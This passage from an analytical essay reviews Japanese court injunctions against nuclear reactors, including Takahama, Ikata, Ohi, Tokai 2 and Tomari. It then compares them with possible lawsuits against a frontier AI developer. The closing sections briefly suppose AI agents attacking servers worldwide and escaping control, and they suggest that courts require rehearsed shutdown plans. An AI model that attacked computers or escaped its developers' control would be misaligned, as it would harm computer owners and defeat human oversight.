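The NRA requires a plant to withstand a "standard ground motion," the strongest shaking that engineers expect at its site. Judge Hideaki Higuchi and two colleagues in Fukui noted that earthquakes had exceeded the expected shaking five times at four plants in less than ten years. Japan had fewer than 20 nuclear sites, so this was about once every 40 years per site. The Japan Times' *Takahama nuclear restart injunction polarizing* (2015) reports that Higuchi saw no justification for basing the standard on average earthquakes when a plant has to be ready for a remote possibility.

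This was the best statistical argument in any of the cases, but the five failed estimates predated the 2013 standards, so the failures did not directly show that the new estimates were too low. In December 2015 other judges of the Fukui court accepted the new standards and lifted the order. They also refused to block two reactors at the Ohi plant, according to Reuters' *Japan court clears way to restarting Kansai Electric nuclear plants*.

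Kansai Electric, which owns both plants, restarted Takahama 3 on January 29, 2016. Residents of neighboring Shiga Prefecture had asked the court in Otsu for their own order. On March 9 Judge Yoshihiko Yamamoto ruled that the company had not shown the reactors to be safe, and Kansai Electric shut down Takahama 3 the next day. This was the first time a Japanese court had stopped a running reactor. Takahama 4 was already offline because of an electrical fault, so only two reactors in the country were still generating power, according to The Japan Times' *Takahama injunction delivers body blow to Japan's nuclear power industry* (2016).

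The company asked the Otsu court to suspend the order, but the court refused in June. The company then lost its objection and appealed on July 14, according to World Nuclear News' *High court lifts Takahama injunction*. In August it removed the fuel from both reactors. The Osaka High Court lifted the order the following March, after concluding that the standards and the company's explanation were adequate.

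#### Ikata

In March 2017 the Hiroshima District Court refused to stop Ikata 3, finding the Nuclear Regulation Authority's approval "not unreasonable," according to Japan Press Weekly's *Court rejects injunction request against restart of Ikata NPP* (2017). The residents appealed, and in December the Hiroshima High Court ruled in their favor.

The high court based its order on the risk from Mount Aso, a volcano 130 kilometers from the plant. In an eruption about 90,000 years ago, flows of hot gas and rock had traveled farther than that, and the court considered the regulator's estimate of the risk inadequate, as NS Energy reports. The judges were applying the NRA's own guidelines, which required a company that could not rule out a giant eruption to plan for the largest known one. Other judges of the same court lifted the order on September 25, 2018, five days before it was due to expire.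 Japan Press Weekly's *Court in reversal okays restart of operations of Ikata NPP No.3 reactor* (2018) reports that the decision angered local residents.

In January 2020 the Hiroshima High Court stopped Ikata 3 again. This time it found that Shikoku Electric, the operator, had not properly investigated a fault near the plant and had underestimated how large a volcanic eruption could be. The court reversed itself once more in March 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Mixed court rulings for Japanese reactors* (2021). The reactor was already offline for inspection when the court issued each of its two orders, so the orders only delayed its restart.

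The Fukui court took about four months to rule and the Otsu court about thirteen. The Hiroshima High Court issued its order only after lower courts had refused. A Japanese provisional disposition binds a company immediately, but it takes much longer to get than the order over one ChatGPT account, which took four days.

### Judgments after a full trial

In May 2014, before the Takahama orders, Judge Higuchi's court barred Kansai Electric from running Ohi 3 and 4. The company appealed and restarted the reactors in 2018, before the high court overturned the judgment that July. The judgment therefore never prevented the plant from running.

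The only judgment since Fukushima to cancel an NRA approval also concerned Ohi. Under the agency's guidelines, reviewers were to consider how far real earthquakes vary from the average of past data. In December 2020 the Osaka District Court held that the NRA had not asked whether the earthquake estimate for Ohi needed an extra margin. The Osaka High Court restored the approval in May 2026, holding that the guidelines did not require the agency to ask this and that the company's cautious assumptions already covered the variation, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka High Court Backs Safety Approval for Oi N-Reactors* (2026).

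The Tokai No. 2 plant stands 110 kilometers from Tokyo, with nearly a million people living nearby. In March 2021 the Mito District Court barred its operator from running it because there was no adequate plan for evacuating them (AP, 2021). The operator had planned new seawalls and backup power supplies, according to JURIST's *Japan court blocks reopening of remodeled aging nuclear power plant* (2021), but these would not help people escape if they failed to prevent an accident. The court granted the order to the 79 of the 224 plaintiffs who lived closest to the plant and refused it to the rest, according to the published judgment (2021).

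The operator told the Tokyo High Court that the evacuation plan was unfinished and that it was too early for judges to assess it, according to JAIF. In saying so, the operator also conceded the residents' main point. As far as press reports show, the appeal is still pending. The plant remains closed for other reasons. The operator had to change the design after defects, such as gaps in the concrete of a seawall's foundation, came to light in 2023. In October 2026 it postponed the end of the safety work to February 2029, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

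The Sapporo District Court ruled against the Tomari plant in May 2022. After almost nine years of review by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), the plant's operator still could not show that its seawall would withstand an earthquake followed by a tsunami, and the judges decided not to wait any longer. The operator appealed. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Yuichi Kaido, discusses the judgment in a 2022 presentation on reactor suits.

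### More than four years without a new order

As far as press reports show, no Japanese court has stopped a reactor since the Sapporo judgment. Between November 2024 and July 2026, courts ruled against reactor opponents at least ten times:

| Date | Court | Reactors | Rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Sendai High Court | Onagawa 2 | 1 |
| March 2025 | Nagoya District Court | Takahama 1 and 2 | 1 |
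| November 2025 | Nagoya High Court, Kanazawa branch | Mihama 3; Takahama 1–4 | 2 |
| January 2026 | Fukuoka High Court | Genkai 3 and 4 | 2 |
| February 2026 | Yamaguchi District Court, Iwakuni branch | Ikata 3 | 1 |
| March 2026 | Toyama District Court | Shika 1 and 2 | 1 |
| May 2026 | Osaka High Court | Ohi 3 and 4 | 1 |
| July 2026 | Kyoto District Court | Ohi 3 and 4 | 1 |

The plaintiffs used several legal routes. In Fukuoka they sued the government and the operator and lost to both, according to Kyushu Electric Power's *Judgments Issued in the Appeal Trials of the Lawsuit Seeking an Injunction* (2026). In Toyama the plaintiffs included shareholders, who argued that a restart could ruin the company. The judge saw no "risk of immediate damage," as quoted in Jiji Press' *Court Rejects Bid to Block Restart of Central Japan N-Reactors* (2026). The Kyoto suit had about 3,400 plaintiffs,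 according to Jiji Press' *Japan Court Nixes Suit Seeking Halt of Oi Nuclear Plant* (2026).

Many of these judges distinguish "concrete" from "abstract" danger. Jiji Press' *Court Rejects Bid to Halt Western Japan N-Reactor* (2026) reports that the Iwakuni court found no concrete danger to the residents' lives or bodies. The Kanazawa judges, who explained the distinction most fully, admitted that nobody could rule out another unforeseen accident. But they reasoned that Japanese law promotes nuclear power despite that possibility, so a general risk of earthquakes was not enough to stop a reactor. They also wrote that courts should play a limited role because they lack expertise and a democratic mandate.

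The residents had argued that the worse the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be before a judge acts, much as Justice Ryan proposed in the Wilsonville landfill case. The Kanazawa judges required a concrete danger no matter how severe the accident might be.

The judges in Kanazawa also rejected the reasoning that had succeeded in Mito. Engineers protect a reactor with five layers of defense, the last of which is evacuation. The Mito court treated a failure of that layer as a danger in itself. The Kanazawa judges said that a bad evacuation plan does not make a release of radiation more likely. That is true, but a bad plan makes a release much deadlier, and each layer is meant to work when the others fail.

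### What the orders cost and what they changed

Shikoku Electric estimated that keeping Ikata 3 offline cost it about ¥3.5 billion a month, mainly for fuel to replace the lost power. The December 2017 order delayed a restart planned for around February 2018, so by late September the order had cost the company roughly ¥25 billion. Shutdowns can also cost customers money. JAIF reports that Kansai Electric used its fuel savings to cut rates after restarting the Ohi reactors.

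Safety improvements that resulted from the orders are much harder to find. The Takahama and Ikata reactors went back into service because judges accepted the existing standards, not because the companies had rebuilt anything to satisfy a court. The NRA did change some of its documents. In March 2018, three months after the first Ikata order, its staff wrote that society accepts the risk of a giant eruption. In June 2022, while the Ohi appeal was pending, the NRA deleted the clause on variation between earthquakes. Both changes made its approvals easier to defend in court but did not make any reactor safer.

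The Mito judgment may have done more good. Two months later the operator's president promised to do his best on a regional evacuation plan, though the company needed local support for a restart anyway.

### Inconsistent judges or a necessary check

Critics can point to Ikata 3, where one high court issued an order to stop the reactor, lifted it, issued another and lifted that too, although the reactor and the science changed much less than the rulings did. The American Nuclear Society's *Who is qualified to determine nuclear plant safety* objects that courts without specialist knowledge were overriding the regulator that had cleared the plants.

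Residents could also try several courts, and an order from any one of them would stop the reactor. JAIF reports that they sought orders against Ikata 3 in Hiroshima, Matsuyama, Oita and Iwakuni. If each of four courts had an independent 20 percent chance of granting an order, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent.

The other main criticism is that some judges demanded zero risk. Higuchi wanted standards so strict that a serious accident would be practically impossible. The Supreme Court had expressed a similar idea in 1992, when it said the purpose of safety reviews was to ensure that a disaster would not happen "by any chance." But it was describing the experts' goal, and it told judges to check whether the experts' work was unreasonable. The Kanazawa judges had a fair point that requiring perfect earthquake prediction would amount to a ban on nuclear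 power, which is a choice for the legislature.

Defenders of the shutdown orders answer that judicial deference had already failed. Before 2011, judges usually sided with the power companies, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Judges tend to side with utilities in atomic power plant cases*. One exception came in 2006, when the Kanazawa District Court ordered the Shika 2 reactor to close, but a higher court reversed the order. World Nuclear News' *High court overturns Shika 2 shutdown order* explains that the reactor's operator had failed to report a 15-minute uncontrolled chain reaction at the neighboring reactor in 1999. The district court judges did not know about the accident because it became public only in 2007.

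Meiji University's *Courts follow the judgment framework established before the Fukushima nuclear disaster* argues that courts should now examine reactor safety strictly, as independent third parties. It praises the Otsu court for identifying problems with the earthquake estimate and the backup power. Sota Nakagawa, a lawyer for the residents suing over Ikata, accuses some judges of following the government's wish to return to nuclear power. In notes for a 2026 study meeting on the appeal, Nakagawa complains that a 484-page judgment has only about two pages on the Fukushima accident.

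Both sides are partly right. After Fukushima, it was reasonable for judges to make companies and the regulator justify themselves in public, and the 1992 test gave them a sensible way to do it. Judges did worst when they had to choose between experts on questions such as the next eruption of Mount Aso. None of the halted reactors has since had a major accident, but this does not show that the orders were mistaken, because a real danger can exist for decades without causing an accident.

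### How far the comparison with AI holds

| | Japanese reactor | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Needs the regulator's approval to restart | Needs no license to train or test |
| What a judge can review | Published standards and a review lasting years | Mostly the developer's own policies and tests |
| Evidence of risk | Decades of earthquake and operating records | A short record of incidents, and none of a catastrophe |
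| Who is exposed | People within a measurable distance | Potentially anyone with a connected computer |
| Effect of a one-year halt | The same reactor can restart | Rivals may have released several better models |

Japanese judges acted as a second check on a regulator. The Kanazawa judges deferred to a review in which many experts spent years on each reactor. An American judge in an AI case would have no such review to defer to or examine for mistakes.

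Japanese courts also used distance to help decide who could sue. In a case about extending the life of two Takahama reactors, the Nagoya District Court allowed suits by people within 170 kilometers, where an accident might force them to evacuate, according to the Ministry of Justice's 2025 summary of the judgment. There is no comparable distance limit for an AI agent that can attack a server on any continent.

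The rule about documents is the part of the Japanese approach that would transfer best. The Supreme Court made the government explain itself first because the government held all the evidence, and California says the same of OpenAI. A judge could require OpenAI to show that its test networks were secure without assuming that they were dangerous. American courts rarely shift the burden of proof this way, so a legislature would probably have to enact the rule. Without a licensing agency, the burden would fall on the developer. The Kanazawa judges' objection would then be weaker, because an AI developer usually does write its own standards and review its own models.

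The Mito judgment is also useful because the judges did not have to settle any dispute about earthquakes to see that there was no plan for evacuating nearly a million people. A judge could similarly ask whether a developer has rehearsed shutting down its agents, who would warn the owners of computers under attack, and how soon. A missing plan would not prove that agents are about to escape, but it would justify an order to prepare one before the next risky test. It would not justify a freeze on all development.

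The Japanese record is discouraging for the nonprofits. The residents had personal rights to rely on, a rule that made the government justify its approval, and a recent disaster at a similar plant, yet no emergency order they won lasted more than about 14 months. But an AI developer sued in several states might have to win in every court, as Ikata's operator did.
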